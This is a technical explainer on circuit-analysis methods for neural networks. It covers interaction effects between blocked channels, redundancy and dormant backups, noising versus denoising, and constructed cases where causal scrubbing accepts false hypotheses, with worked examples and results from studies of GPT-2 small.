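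A channel can also be smaller than a node. An activation is a vector h, and a projection P picks out the part of it that lies in a chosen subspace, such as a direction that seems to encode a name. To block only that part, the experimenter uses

h_blocked = P·h_replacement + (h − P·h)

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat this as another rewrite of the graph, with the projection and the remainder as two nodes that sum to the original node.

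### Alone, together and all but one

Each of n channels can be blocked or open, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. A much smaller design has one run with nothing blocked, one with every channel blocked, and two for each channel, one blocking only that channel and one leaving only that channel open. For ten channels, this takes 22 runs instead of 1,024.

Blocking one channel alone tests only whether the network needs it while the others still work, so testing whether a set of channels is jointly necessary requires blocking all of them at once. If the behaviour survives, enough information must be reaching the output through a channel outside the set. This happened when Wang and colleagues blocked all three name mover heads and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Backup heads, which contribute little until other heads are blocked, had taken over part of the name movers' function.

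If the joint block breaks the behaviour, leaving one channel open tests whether that channel is enough to preserve it. Without the joint result, this test shows little, because the unlisted channels are open too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran a version of this test on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. With two of the 144 heads open, the network recovered 72.8% of the behaviour on their scale, and with eight open, 98.0%. The MLPs stayed open throughout, so the eight heads are nearly sufficient only in combination with the MLPs.

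A set of activations can include idle members even if blocking the whole set breaks the behaviour. For example, if one head carries all the information, blocking it along with nine idle heads still breaks the behaviour. The replacement values may also have disrupted the network by themselves, which researchers can check with matched controls. To find idle heads, Wang and colleagues paired each head in their circuit with a set of other heads chosen to expose its contribution. They blocked that set first, then blocked the head as well and measured the further change. Every head passed, but the bar was low, since the smallest changes were only about 1% of the original logit difference.

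The reduced design can also miss how many channels the network needs. Suppose five identical components take a majority vote, a simplified version of a case that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe. Blocking any one component changes nothing, while blocking all five, or all but one, breaks the behaviour. These runs don't show that three open components are enough, whichever three they are. A researcher who leaves three open will get a perfect score and may report a circuit of three, even though the other two do the same job.

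### The interaction between two channels

For two channels, leaving only A open is the same as blocking B, so three blocked conditions complete the design. Let E(A) be the drop in performance when the experimenter blocks A alone, and E(AB) the drop when both are blocked. The interaction effect is

I(A, B) = E(AB) − E(A) − E(B)

The table shows the drops for some simple structures, on a scale where 1 is the whole behaviour.

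| Structure | E(A) | E(B) | E(AB) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both needed, or in series | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The last row covers two different structures. A and B may each use different information from the input, with the output depending on both, or they may form a chain in which A feeds B and B feeds the output. In either structure, blocking one of them is enough to stop the behaviour, so blocking A, B, or both causes the same drop.

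To tell whether A and B form a chain or the output needs each separately, the experimenter can block A while holding B at its original value. In a chain, the behaviour survives because B already contains the information it would have received from A. If the output needs A and B separately, the behaviour still breaks. Checking only whether B's activation changes when A is blocked gives weaker evidence, since the change may have nothing to do with the behaviour.

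The interaction also depends on how the model's performance is measured. Suppose two independent channels each add 2 to the logit of the correct answer in a yes-or-no task, and the model is undecided when both are blocked. Blocking either channel lowers the logit by 2 and blocking both lowers it by 4, so the interaction in logits is 0. The probability of the correct answer falls from 98.2% to 88.1% with one channel blocked and to 50% with both. These are drops of 10.1 and 48.2 percentage points, so the interaction in probabilities is about +28 points, although neither channel backs up the other.

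Unsigned measures such as KL divergence can also make additive effects look like an interaction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe two paths that cancel, one adding x and the other subtracting it. Blocking either path changes the output, but blocking both with the same replacement changes nothing. If we measure only the size of each change, the effects are 1, 1 and 0, for an interaction of −2. With signed changes, the single effects are +1 and −1, and the interaction is 0.

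With three channels, comparing the joint drop with the sum of the single drops does not show whether a surplus comes from a pair or from all three. The third-order interaction subtracts what the pairs already explain:

I(A, B, C) = E(ABC) − E(AB) − E(AC) − E(BC) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C)

If A and B can replace each other and C has no effect, E(AB) and E(ABC) are both 1 and the rest are 0, so the third-order term is 0. If any one of the three is enough, only E(ABC) is 1, so the term is +1.

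### Damaging and restoring runs

All the drops so far come from noising, which damages an ordinary run. Denoising restores channels in a corrupted run and gives different results for the same structures, as Heimersheim and Nanda showed for AND and OR.

| Structure | Restore A | Restore B | Restore both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
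| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| In series | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The results for "either suffices" and "both needed" are swapped between damaging and restoring runs. A chain gives the same numbers in both kinds of run, since restoring A lets B recompute correctly and a restored B no longer depends on A. Restoring runs alone therefore can't distinguish a chain from "either suffices", and damaging runs alone can't distinguish it from "both needed", but together they distinguish all four structures.

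In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use this asymmetry to label the edges of a circuit. They search for a circuit once with damaging runs and once with restoring runs. They label an edge AND if it appears only in the damaging search, OR if it appears only in the restoring search, and ADDER, for an additive contribution, if it appears in both. The labels describe how several edges combine at the node that receives them.

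To check the labels, they removed one or two edges into the same node in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They report how much of the node's effect on the output remained, in KL divergence. Converted into drops, their figures come close to the ideal patterns:

| Label | Block one edge | Block the other | Block both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.44 |
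| OR | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.28 | +0.26 |
| ADDER | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | +0.03 |

Part of this agreement follows from the method, because an edge can only get the label OR if the damaging search skipped it. It is more informative that removing two OR edges together has a clear effect. The labels also fit what other researchers had found about the heads' functions. OR edges into a node came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND edges usually came from heads with different functions.

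The same rule also labels an edge in a simple chain as additive, because the edge shows up in both searches. The labels also depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the damaging search keeps many more, some additive edges appear only there and are mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore compare circuits of equal size. They acknowledge that the method cannot identify other kinds of logic, such as an exclusive OR, in which the output needs exactly one of two inputs.

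Using both directions seems to find channels that damaging runs miss. With a gradient-based search and a limit of 1,000 edges, removing the circuit found by damaging runs alone left the model with 39% accuracy on the indirect-object task. Removing a circuit of the same size found by the combined search left it with 26%.

### Two meanings of redundancy

Papers use "redundancy" for interactions of opposite sign. Wang and colleagues use it for heads that do the same job, and their example is two identical routes, either of which is enough. Blocking both has a larger effect than the sum of the drops from blocking each alone, so the interaction is positive. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, calls a joint effect redundant when it is smaller than the sum of the individual effects, which makes the interaction negative.

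That study used Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene-activity data from about 100 million single cells. Kendiukhov used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many features that are each active on only a few inputs. He chose eight sets of three features, most of them related to the same biological process, and set the features to zero in all seven possible combinations, on 200 cells each. He then measured the change in features in a late layer and divided the joint effect by the sum of the single effects. This ratio would be 1 if the effects were additive. It averaged about 0.74 for pairs and about 0.59 for triples. Of 5,000 measured effects, 94.1% were below the sum and 0.14% were above it.

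The data don't support either of Kendiukhov's conclusions very well, that each feature carries a redundant copy of the information or that the model has no gates that require several of these features at once. If any one feature were enough, blocking just one would do almost nothing and the ratio would be far above 1. If the late layer needed all the features at once, the ratio would be 0.5 for pairs and 0.33 for triples, so such gates would tend to produce a ratio below 1.

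A chain of features would also give 0.5 and 0.33. Each set takes one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11, so the earlier features may feed into the later ones. Once two features in a chain are blocked, blocking the third would add little, and Kendiukhov found that the third feature usually added almost nothing. Blocking the early feature while holding the later ones fixed would help test this explanation.

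### The cost of trying every combination

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs and 144 × 143 × 142 / 6 = 487,344 triples. With 200 sentences per combination, testing every pair takes about 2 million runs, and testing every triple takes about 97 million. There are about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of all sizes. Even the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have more than 67 million subsets.

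Researchers can test single channels with less computation by using attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the individual effects of all the replacements at once. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, reports that this takes two forward passes and one backward pass. But each estimate is for replacing one channel while all the others still work. When either of two channels is enough, both can therefore score near zero. In a tiny transformer that Chen and colleagues built with two heads joined by OR, a gradient-based search in damaging runs found neither head.

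Sampling tests only some of the combinations. Wang and colleagues used it to check whether their circuit was complete. If it is, blocking any subset of its heads should leave the circuit and the full model with about the same performance. They tried ten random subsets, each group of heads with a shared function, and ten subsets built greedily, one head at a time, to make the gap in performance as large as possible. The random subsets and the groups showed only small gaps, but the greedy subsets produced gaps of up to 3.09 in logit difference, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. Random sampling missed these large gaps, possibly because blocking many random heads tends to break both the circuit and the full model. Small samples are also noisy. Chen and colleagues found that with five random subsets, the score for one circuit averaged 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6.

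In a conditional search, the researcher blocks the channels already found and then tests the remaining ones one at a time. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers this way, by blocking the three name movers and repeating the single-head scan to look for heads that had become important. Each round takes at most 144 tests instead of thousands. The search can still fail when more than two channels are equivalent. If A, B and C each suffice, blocking either B or C after A has no effect, because the remaining channel is still enough.

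The ACDC algorithm of Conmy and colleagues does better because it keeps every removal in place for the rest of the search. It removes A and then B, since neither removal changes anything, and keeps C because C is the only one left. The final circuit contains one of the three, and which one depends on the order of the search. A researcher can block C from the start and run the search again to find B, then block both and find A, but each equivalent channel requires a full search.

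## What theory says when channels carry the same information

When several channels carry the same information, causal scrubbing and blocking can give different answers about which channels matter. Two networks small enough to work out by hand show how this happens.

### Three copies and a majority vote

Let z be a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Three channels, A, B and C, each copy z, and the output is whichever value at least two of them hold. The correct output is z, so the intact network is always right.

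If an experimenter blocks A by resampling, A holds the bit from a random input. B and C still hold z and form the majority, so accuracy stays at 100%. Blocking only B or only C has the same result. If the experimenter blocks A and B with the same random input, their replaced bits are always equal and form the majority. These bits match z half the time, so accuracy falls to 50%. Accuracy drops by 0 when one channel is blocked and by 0.5 when A and B are blocked together, so the interaction effect is +0.5.

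The table shows how different hypotheses fare under causal scrubbing, with r and s standing for random bits.

| Channels the hypothesis includes | Votes from A, B and C | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | z, z, z | 100% |
| A and B | z, z, r | 100% |
| A and C | z, r, z | 100% |
| B and C | r, z, z | 100% |
| Only A, with one random input for B and C | z, r, r | 50% |
| Only A, with separate random inputs for B and C | z, r, s | 75% |

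Scrubbing replaces an included channel's activation only with one from an input that has the same z, so that channel's vote never changes. When the hypothesis includes only A, the algorithm by default gives B and C the same random input, so they outvote A whenever their shared bit differs from z. With separate random inputs, the majority is wrong only when B's and C's bits both differ from z, which happens a quarter of the time.

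Separate draws normally make a hypothesis easier to refute, but here they raise its score because B and C are less often both wrong. If each error counts as a loss of 1, "only A matters" recovers 50% of the loss with separate draws and 0% with a shared one. With a shared draw, it therefore scores the same as the claim that the output has nothing to do with the input, even though A always holds the right answer.

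The three hypotheses that each leave out one copy all pass. Each result shows only that the network can do without that copy while the other two still hold z, so together they don't show that no copy matters. Geiger and colleagues describe causal scrubbing as a test of whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, and any two copies are sufficient.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, among circuits made of AND, OR and additive nodes, the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour needs every edge into the AND and additive nodes, but only one edge into each OR node. The smallest circuit whose removal breaks the behaviour needs every edge into the OR and additive nodes, but only one edge into each AND node. So a circuit can reproduce the behaviour without including all the edges that must be removed to break it, and vice versa.

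The majority vote is harder to identify than AND or OR. A greedy search drops the first copy it tries and keeps the other two, whether it damages clean runs or restores corrupted ones. Since both searches find the same two edges, Chen and colleagues' rule would label them additive.

When a search has to choose among substitutes, its result may depend on chance. Chen and colleagues repeated their searches of GPT-2 small with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For 1,000-edge circuits on the indirect-object task, pairs of ACDC circuits differed on about 22 more edges when the search used only damaging runs than when it used both kinds. For a method that learns which edges to keep, the gap was about 90 edges. These gaps are small relative to the circuits, so arbitrary choices among substitutes probably affect only a minority of the edges.

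The same difficulty arises in deciding who caused an election result. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, argue that each supporter is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) sets a cause's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the result depend on that cause. In the 11–0 vote, five other voters have to switch before one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the three-copy network, one other copy has to change, so each copy's responsibility is 1/2. The three values add up to 1.5, so they are not shares of a total. But each copy gets a positive score, whereas blocking one copy at a time gives each a score of 0.

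### A dormant backup

In the second network, z is either +1 or −1, and A and B both copy it. The output is A unless A is 0, in which case the output is B. In an ordinary run, A is never 0, so B never affects the output.

| Intervention | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Resample B | A | 100% |
| Set B to zero | A | 100% |
| Resample A | A random value | 50% |
| Set A to zero | B | 100% |
| Resample both | A random value | 50% |
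| Set both to zero | 0 | No answer |

The hypothesis "only A matters" passes causal scrubbing with a score of 100%, because scrubbing randomises B and preserves A's sign. The hypothesis correctly describes the intact network. But setting A to zero changes nothing, so A appears to do nothing. Mean ablation gives the same result because A's mean is 0.

Resampling A shows that the output depends on A. Resampling both channels gives the same 50% as resampling A alone, so comparing the two does not reveal B. Of the six interventions, only setting both channels to zero reveals B, because B takes over when A alone is zero but cannot when it is also zero.

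Redwood Research describes a similar case, a network with three modules that was trained with dropout. Dropout sets random parts of a network to zero during training, so the network learns to work without them. This network normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but if M2 is set to zero, it uses M3 instead and performs almost as well. M2 corresponds to A, and M3 to B. If M2's average activation is 0, zero and mean ablation make M2 look useless, whereas resampling it clearly hurts performance.

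Redwood Research uses the example, which it calls somewhat unrealistic, to argue for resampling. The example also shows a limit of resampling, because M2's resampled activations are ordinary non-zero values that never trigger M3. A researcher who only resamples will describe the intact network correctly but will not discover that it has a backup.

### Overdetermination and preemption

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects such cases to an old problem in philosophy. According to David Lewis's 1973 counterfactual account, an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause but not without it. Blocking one component and checking the output applies this test to a network.

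Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so the breakage doesn't depend on either one individually. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The three-copy network is similar, except that any two copies are enough, rather than any one.

If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's never touches the bottle, but would have broken it if Suzy had missed. This is preemption, and the dormant backup is an example. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* assigns Billy a responsibility of 0 in this case, which fits B having no influence in the intact network.

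Mueller writes that in preemption, simple ablations find the active cause but miss the backup. Resampling does this in the dormant-backup network. Setting one channel to zero at a time finds neither, because the backup replaces everything A did. Ablating with zeros finds the active component only if its backup replaces only part of what that component did.

Neural networks have continuous activations, so overdetermination can be partial. Suppose two neurons feed a logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The function's input is −3 when neither neuron is active, and each active neuron adds 6.

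| Active neurons | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 | 0.9999 |
| One | 3 | 0.953 |
| Neither | −3 | 0.047 |

Blocking either neuron alone lowers the output by about 0.05, and blocking both lowers it by about 0.95. A researcher who keeps only components with an individual effect above 0.1 would leave both neurons out of the circuit.

Two components can also look equivalent because the dataset is narrow. In one of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both help the model predict the name of a country. Their effects may be almost the same on questions about countries but could differ on a wider range of texts.

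Mueller argues that overdetermination should be common, since researchers can often remove much of a trained network without hurting its performance. He acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He also writes that when several components cause the same effect, their contributions will often add up, so each one remains detectable. The OR edges that Chen and colleagues later found in GPT-2 small are some evidence for the simultaneous kind, though that model is not large by current standards.

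Ablating components one at a time avoids a search over millions of sets, but it can miss a few components. Mueller objects to this tradeoff because networks may store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others. Single ablations would then miss those kinds systematically, and researchers would get a biased picture of what networks represent.

Mueller recommends using a conditional search to find backups, as Wang and colleagues did. For overdetermined causes, he recommends searching greedily over sets of components, and says researchers can also inject a component's activation where it is normally absent. A component then belongs in the graph if blocking it weakens the behaviour or injecting it produces the behaviour. He also suggests developing search methods on toy models with overdetermination and preemption built in.

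Injection works when one channel is sufficient on its own, as in an OR. It fails for the three copies, because restoring one in a corrupted run leaves two wrong votes. It also misses the dormant backup, because restoring B has no effect while A holds a wrong but non-zero value. These cases still require interventions on more than one channel.

### Dependence does not always carry through a chain

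Counterfactual dependence is not transitive. The output can depend on V, and V on U, without the output depending on U. In Mueller's counterexample, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and lives. He ducked because of the boulder and lived because he ducked, but he would also have lived if there had been no boulder.

Effects within a network can also cancel. Suppose head U lowers the logit of the correct answer by 2 and also causes a later head V to raise it by 2. Blocking V alone lowers the logit by 2. Blocking U and letting V recompute removes both effects, so the logit stays the same.

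Mueller cites two conditions from Joseph Halpern that together guarantee transitivity for a chain from U through V to the output. For every value V can take, some value of U must produce it, and every path from U to the output must pass through V. Mueller thinks individual neurons and heads will rarely meet them, because many components influence V and many paths go around it. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer is a bottleneck, but it is hard to interpret as a single unit.

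A search that keeps only components with an effect on the final output can therefore miss how the network builds its intermediate results. A published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model, contained a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no edges leading into it. When Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, he found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

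The new search also found features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the texts in the dataset more than the general mechanism. Keeping every local dependence would make the graph too large to understand. Mueller advises researchers to keep some of these dependences, and to read each edge as a claim about only the two nodes it joins unless they have checked that the effect extends beyond those nodes.

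### The interaction inside a single patch

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that even patching a single component involves an interaction. They define the bypass of a component M as everything that reaches the later layers without going through M. Every transformer component has a bypass, because the residual stream carries earlier outputs past it.

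Let Y(bypass, M) be the output, with 1 for activations from the clean input and 0 for activations from the corrupted one. The later layers recompute in every run. The derivation has three steps:

1. Noising puts M's corrupted activation into a clean run. Its effect is N = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0).
2. Denoising puts M's clean activation into a corrupted run. Its effect is D = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0).
3. Subtracting gives INT = N − D = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0), so N = D + INT.

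M changes by the same amount in both experiments, and only the bypass differs. INT therefore measures how much M's effect depends on the rest of the network. It is −1 if either M or its bypass is enough for the behaviour and +1 if both are necessary. These signs are the opposite of those for the interaction effect in damaging runs.

INT also explains why direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect. If P = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) is the effect of making only the bypass clean, the total effect of changing the input is

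Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = D + P + INT

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call D the pure indirect effect because the bypass stays at its corrupted value. D and N are M's effects in two different settings of the network, and neither is the component's true importance.

### When the interaction vanishes and how it grows

INT is 0 if changing the input leaves either M or the bypass unchanged. It is also 0 if M and the bypass have additive effects on the output, as they do when the later layers are linear between the four runs.

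Otherwise, its size depends on how much M and the bypass change and on how sharply the later computation curves. Suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at 0, and the output is its square. M adds 2 to the stream and the bypass adds 3.

| Activations from the clean input | Stream | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| M only | 2 | 4 |
| Bypass only | 3 | 9 |
| Both | 5 | 25 |

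The noising effect is 25 − 9 = 16, the denoising effect is 4 − 0 = 4, and INT is 12. This equals 2 × 3 × 2, the product of the two changes (2 and 3) and the second derivative of the square function (2). Doubling both changes would quadruple INT.

For a real residual stream, the changes are vectors, δ_M and δ_B, and the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. If H̄ is the average Hessian over the region between the four runs, then

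INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

To prove this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the output as a function of two sliders, one that moves M from its corrupted to its clean value and one that does the same for the bypass. N is the change in output when M's slider moves from corrupted to clean with the bypass clean, and D is the same change with the bypass corrupted. Their difference, INT, is the integral of the mixed second derivative over all positions of both sliders, so |INT| is at most ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ times the largest curvature in the region.

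Prompt pairs that differ only slightly should therefore produce small interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by N and by D and measured the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. On a task where one word changes between singular and plural, the correlation was 0.996. On the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

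They use the same reasoning to explain why Vig and colleagues found little interaction in their gender-bias experiments, where the prompts differed by one pronoun. That explanation may be incomplete, because their own rank correlation on a gender-bias task was only 0.603.

The two measures can agree because close prompt pairs hide part of the mechanism. With swapped names, both prompts contain a repeated name, and none of the four heads labelled as induction heads in the indirect-object circuit ranks in the top 26 under noising. With unrelated names, one of these heads ranks second.

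Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested 129 transformers compiled from human-written programs, which researchers use as benchmarks because the correct circuit is known. In 99 of them, INT was effectively zero for every component and input pair. A patching method can therefore do well on these benchmarks without being tested on the interactions that occur in trained models.

### Pairs and larger groups

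Blocking several components together introduces further interactions between them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for any number of components, the joint drop is exactly the sum of the single drops and one interaction for every subset of two or more components. They then split each single drop into D and INT. Many of the interactions between components may be close to zero.

In the majority vote, the single drops are 0, each pair has an interaction of +0.5, and the joint drop for all three is 0.5, so the third-order interaction is −1. Noising and denoising both give 0 for each copy, so INT is also 0. The copies look irrelevant on every single-component measure, even though only they carry the answer.

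Blocking more components first doesn't always reveal another component's effect. C's effect rises from 0 to 0.5 when A is blocked, but returns to 0 when B is blocked too, because the vote is then lost whether or not C is blocked. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that, in general, the change in a component's effect is the sum of all interactions that component shares with members of the blocked set.

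Interactions among more than two components also occur in trained models. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measured how blocking groups of attention heads changed a model's preference between two names. After accounting for pairs of groups, a three-way interaction of 0.319 remained under mean ablation and 0.601 under zero ablation. For comparison, mean-ablating one group, the primary heads, lowered the preference by about 0.304.

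### The test on the indirect-object heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then tested the theory on the indirect-object circuit, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair had three unrelated names. The table gives average effects on the logit difference, with each head's rank among all 144 heads in brackets. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Head | Role in the circuit | Denoising effect | Noising effect | INT |
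|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | Steers name movers away from the repeated name | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | Helps detect the repeated name | +0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | +0.544 |

Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run strongly favours the right name, but removing it from a clean run does little, evidently because other parts of the network make up for most of the loss. Removing 9.6 from a clean run even improves performance. Heads 8.6, 5.5 and 3.0 show the opposite pattern. Restoring one of them alone has almost no effect, because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for the rest of the circuit to use.

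A researcher who keeps the top 26 heads will therefore miss different parts of the circuit depending on the measure. The top 26 by noising include all nine heads that help detect the repetition but not head 9.6, while the top 26 by denoising include 9.6 but only one of the nine. Both rankings use effects averaged over sentences, and these effects vary a lot from sentence to sentence. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than its average.

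The circuit has four heads that steer the name movers. Each of these interacted negatively with each of the nine detecting heads, as we would expect from a chain. The interactions for the 36 pairs ranged from −0.004 to −0.503.

The results for backup heads are less clear. Four of the eight heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups behave like name movers, and all four have a negative INT. If they were standing in for the name movers, their effects should grow when the experimenter blocks the three name movers. For three of them, the effect changed by at most 0.02. Another backup, 10.2, had an INT of only −0.07, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

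A negative INT therefore suggests that something in the network overlaps with a head, but it doesn't identify what that something is. Wang and colleagues chose their backups by direct effects under mean ablation, while the new figures are total effects under resampling, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a clearer case of overlap in the early MLPs of GPT-2 small, on prompts about the year a war ended. Blocking the layer 1 MLP lowered the model's logit difference by 0.374, blocking the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517, and blocking both lowered it by 1.107. The interaction is about +0.22, the amount by which the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. Each MLP had a clear effect alone, which fits Mueller's expectation that redundant components will often remain detectable.

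### What the network uses and what it could use

The dormant backup, B, is irrelevant to the question of what the intact network uses, but it is essential to the separate question of what the network could use if part of it were missing.

Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing to answer the first question, whether a component's activations carry information that matters to the current model. In Redwood's view, deleting the component replaces the model with a slightly different one. Resampling removes only the activation's connection to the current input.

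| Intervention | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Resample one channel | Does the network need this channel's information while the others still have theirs? |
| Causal scrubbing | Is the information in the included channels enough when the rest is random? |
| Resample a set together | Does the network need the information that the set carries? |
| Set one channel to zero | Can the network do the task without this channel? |
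| Set a whole set to zero | Can the network do the task without any of them? |

Zeroing is only a rough test of the second question, because a network may respond to an unusual value in ways unrelated to a backup. The first question isn't always clear-cut either. The three copies in the majority vote are always identical in an ordinary run, so a network that used only A would give exactly the same outputs. Resampling distinguishes these two networks by making the copies differ, which never happens in normal use.

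A component can even have opposite effects in intact and damaged networks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that blocking the 118 heads outside the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was working, so those heads help the intact model. When the circuit was already blocked, blocking them raised the logit difference by 1.08, which means they push the damaged model towards the wrong name.

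Components that can restore an answer are also not necessarily the ones the model needs. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) tested this in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each of five prompts, it identified places where clean activations restored the answer in a corrupted run, then set the same places to zero in the clean run. The two effects differed on every prompt, by 0.224 to 0.852 on the paper's scale.

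## Constructed cases in which causal scrubbing accepts a false hypothesis

Researchers can tell when causal scrubbing gives the wrong result only if they already know the network's mechanism. In 2023 a group of researchers built small computational graphs by hand, each performing a simple task such as adding digits. The correct hypothesis for each was an exact copy of the graph. The researchers changed the copy to make it wrong, ran Redwood Research's implementation of causal scrubbing with 10,000 random resamples, and checked whether the loss got worse. Causal scrubbing works on any computational graph, so a false hypothesis that passes in these cases could also pass in a trained network. The researchers made no claim about how often that happens.

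### Wrong steps with the right answer

One graph added four digits, one after another. The researchers wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the graph could add them, and measured the squared error of the total. The correct order had a loss of 0, as did the order with the first two digits swapped, because their sum stays the same. The other orders had higher losses, which increased as the hypothesis got more of the additions wrong. Shuffled labels gave a loss of 68.2.

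All 24 orders produce the same total. Causal scrubbing can still distinguish most of them because each partial sum has its own node. Suppose the graph starts by adding the first and second digits, but under the hypothesis it adds the first and third. Causal scrubbing may then replace 2, 9, 4 with 5, 0, 1 at that node, because the first and third digits add up to 6 in both. The node's real activation drops from 11 to 5, which makes the total wrong.

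Causal scrubbing can distinguish between formulas with the same outputs only if the hypothesis describes the intermediate steps. Another graph took two digits from 1 to 9 and gave a true-or-false answer after several steps. The hypothesis replaced these steps with a single node and a different formula that gives the same answers for all these digits. Its scrubbed loss was 0, the same as for the correct hypothesis, while random labels gave 0.49. Two such formulas can disagree on other inputs. For example, "the first number is larger" and "the first number's square is larger" agree for positive numbers but not for −3 and 2.

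The researchers called such a hypothesis too unspecific. "This part sorts a list" is similarly unspecific because it is true of both quicksort and mergesort, which sort through different steps. A commenter objected that causal scrubbing can separate the two algorithms if the researcher splits the interpretation into more nodes. A detailed quicksort hypothesis should fail on a network that uses mergesort. The digit-adding experiment supports this, at least on a small scale. The researchers agreed that more specific hypotheses solve the problem, but said the problem is easy to miss in practice when one algorithm seems obvious.

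### Gains that hide losses

The same study also found false hypotheses that pass even though they predict outputs that differ from the network's. The researchers attributed this to cancellation, in which scrubbing improves the network's performance on some inputs and worsens it on others, leaving the average unchanged.

In the simplest example, the task is to compute the exclusive OR of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The model does this badly because it always returns the first bit. The hypothesis is that it returns the second bit, so causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and replaces the first at random.

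| Input | Correct answer | Model's answer | Original error | Average scrubbed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 both before and after scrubbing (the experiment measured 0.51, presumably because of sampling noise). The researchers counted this as 100% of the loss recovered. But random labels also give an average error of 0.5, so the formula for loss recovered divides zero by zero and the score is meaningless here.

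Their other example avoids this problem. The task is to add up a list of digits followed by a last element that is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The model adds up all the elements correctly and then adds 2. According to the hypothesis, the model ignores the last element, so causal scrubbing replaces that element at random while the correct answer stays the same.

| Last element | Replacement | Share of runs | Error |
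|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 |

The average error is (2 + 0 + 4 + 2) / 4 = 2, as before. Random labels give an error of 6, so the loss recovered is (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%, even though the model uses the last element.

Cancellation can only happen if the model makes mistakes, since scrubbing can't improve a perfect model. Without the extra 2, the original error would be 0 and the scrubbed error 1, so the hypothesis would fail. It would also fail if the model added 1 instead of 2, because the error would rise from 1 to 1.5. Switching to squared error would also expose the false hypothesis, because the original model scores 4 and the scrubbed one scores (4 + 0 + 16 + 4) / 4 = 6.

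### Checking each example

The researchers recommended looking at the loss on individual examples instead of the average. In the list task, the average error falls from 2 to 1 for lists that end in 1, and rises from 2 to 3 for lists that end in −1. These changes cancel to give an average of 0, but the average of their absolute values is 1. Redwood Research told the researchers it had also started to look at individual losses.

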